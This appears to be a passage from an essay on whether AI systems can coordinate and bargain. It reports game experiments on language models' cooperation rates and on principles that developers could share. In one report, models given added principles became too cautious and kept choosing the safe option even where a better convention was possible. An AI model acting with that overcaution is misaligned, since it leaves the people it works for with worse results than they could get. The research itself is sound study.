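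The results on cooperation bear more directly on whether training makes models alike. In games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, it fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperating in these games differs from choosing between equilibria, and cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. But the opposite trends at the two companies are evidence against the idea that progress alone makes agents play alike.

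### From language models to ideal reasoners

None of these models is an ideal reasoner, so their failures cannot show that ideal reasoners would fail. Some of the failures are simple errors, such as GPT-4 not following a partner who alternates, or Alice turning on the light for both animals. More capable agents should make fewer of these errors, and the high scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash suggest that some models already do.

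The models' successes don't show that reasoning is enough either. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro agree on what a light means because they had the same training. If reasoning had produced the agreement, GPT-5.2 should have reached the same convention, and a model that reasoned for longer should have found it more reliably. An experiment could test this by pairing models from different developers, giving them different interests, scrambling the labels and then varying how much they reason. Affonso's matches between models from different developers come closest to this, but they don't show how more reasoning would affect the rate of failed demands.

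The game with the cat and the dog suggests that better reasoning would help players recognise when to settle for a safe payoff. An ideal Alice who knew that she and Bob had no convention would remove the wall, and they would get 5 instead of gambling. She could not get them 10, because she could not work out by reasoning alone how Bob reads the light. Likewise, players of the 40/50/60 game who realise they can't predict each other's demands with any confidence should ask for the safe 40. Capable agents might avoid many of the worst failures in this way, which supports DiGiovanni's expectation. But a player with good evidence that most strangers give way should still demand 60, and sometimes two such players will meet and both demand 60.

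Real AI systems could do better than ideal strangers because their developers train them on much of the same human writing, and they may pick up the same conventions from it. This advantage has little to do with rationality, and it is unclear how far it would extend to a dispute in which the conventions favour one side.

### Agreeing on principles beforehand

Developers could also deliberately give their systems shared principles. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles that direct models to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace and any assignment of roles that could be reversed. When they added these to every model's instructions, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. The principles helped less when models wrote programs. They also made models too cautious in games where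 players could develop a convention during play, so the models kept taking the safe option.

All these games were purely cooperative, but the principles can also be applied to bargaining. A ban on reversible roles rules out 60-40 and 40-60 and leaves the even split. In Chicken, it rules out both equilibria in which neither driver randomises. Hayler and colleagues also had an AI system search for better principles, and it proposed preferring actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. In the 40/50/60 game, that seems to mean demanding 40, which is safe but wasteful if both players do it.

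Any such text works only if the developers on both sides adopt it, or at least compatible ones. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that developers should not leave the problem to the systems they build, even if those systems faithfully pursue their developers' goals. He thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than more far-sighted successors would be. One plausible reason is that people who cannot yet foresee the disputes do not know which bargaining rule would favour them, so they have less to fight over when choosing one.

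Torges writes that developers could either build separate systems that are compatible with each other or build one system together. A joint system would have no counterpart to miscoordinate with. He considers it preferable from an altruistic point of view, but sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer keeping their own systems. They would also have to agree on the joint system's aims, and each would prefer aims closer to its own.
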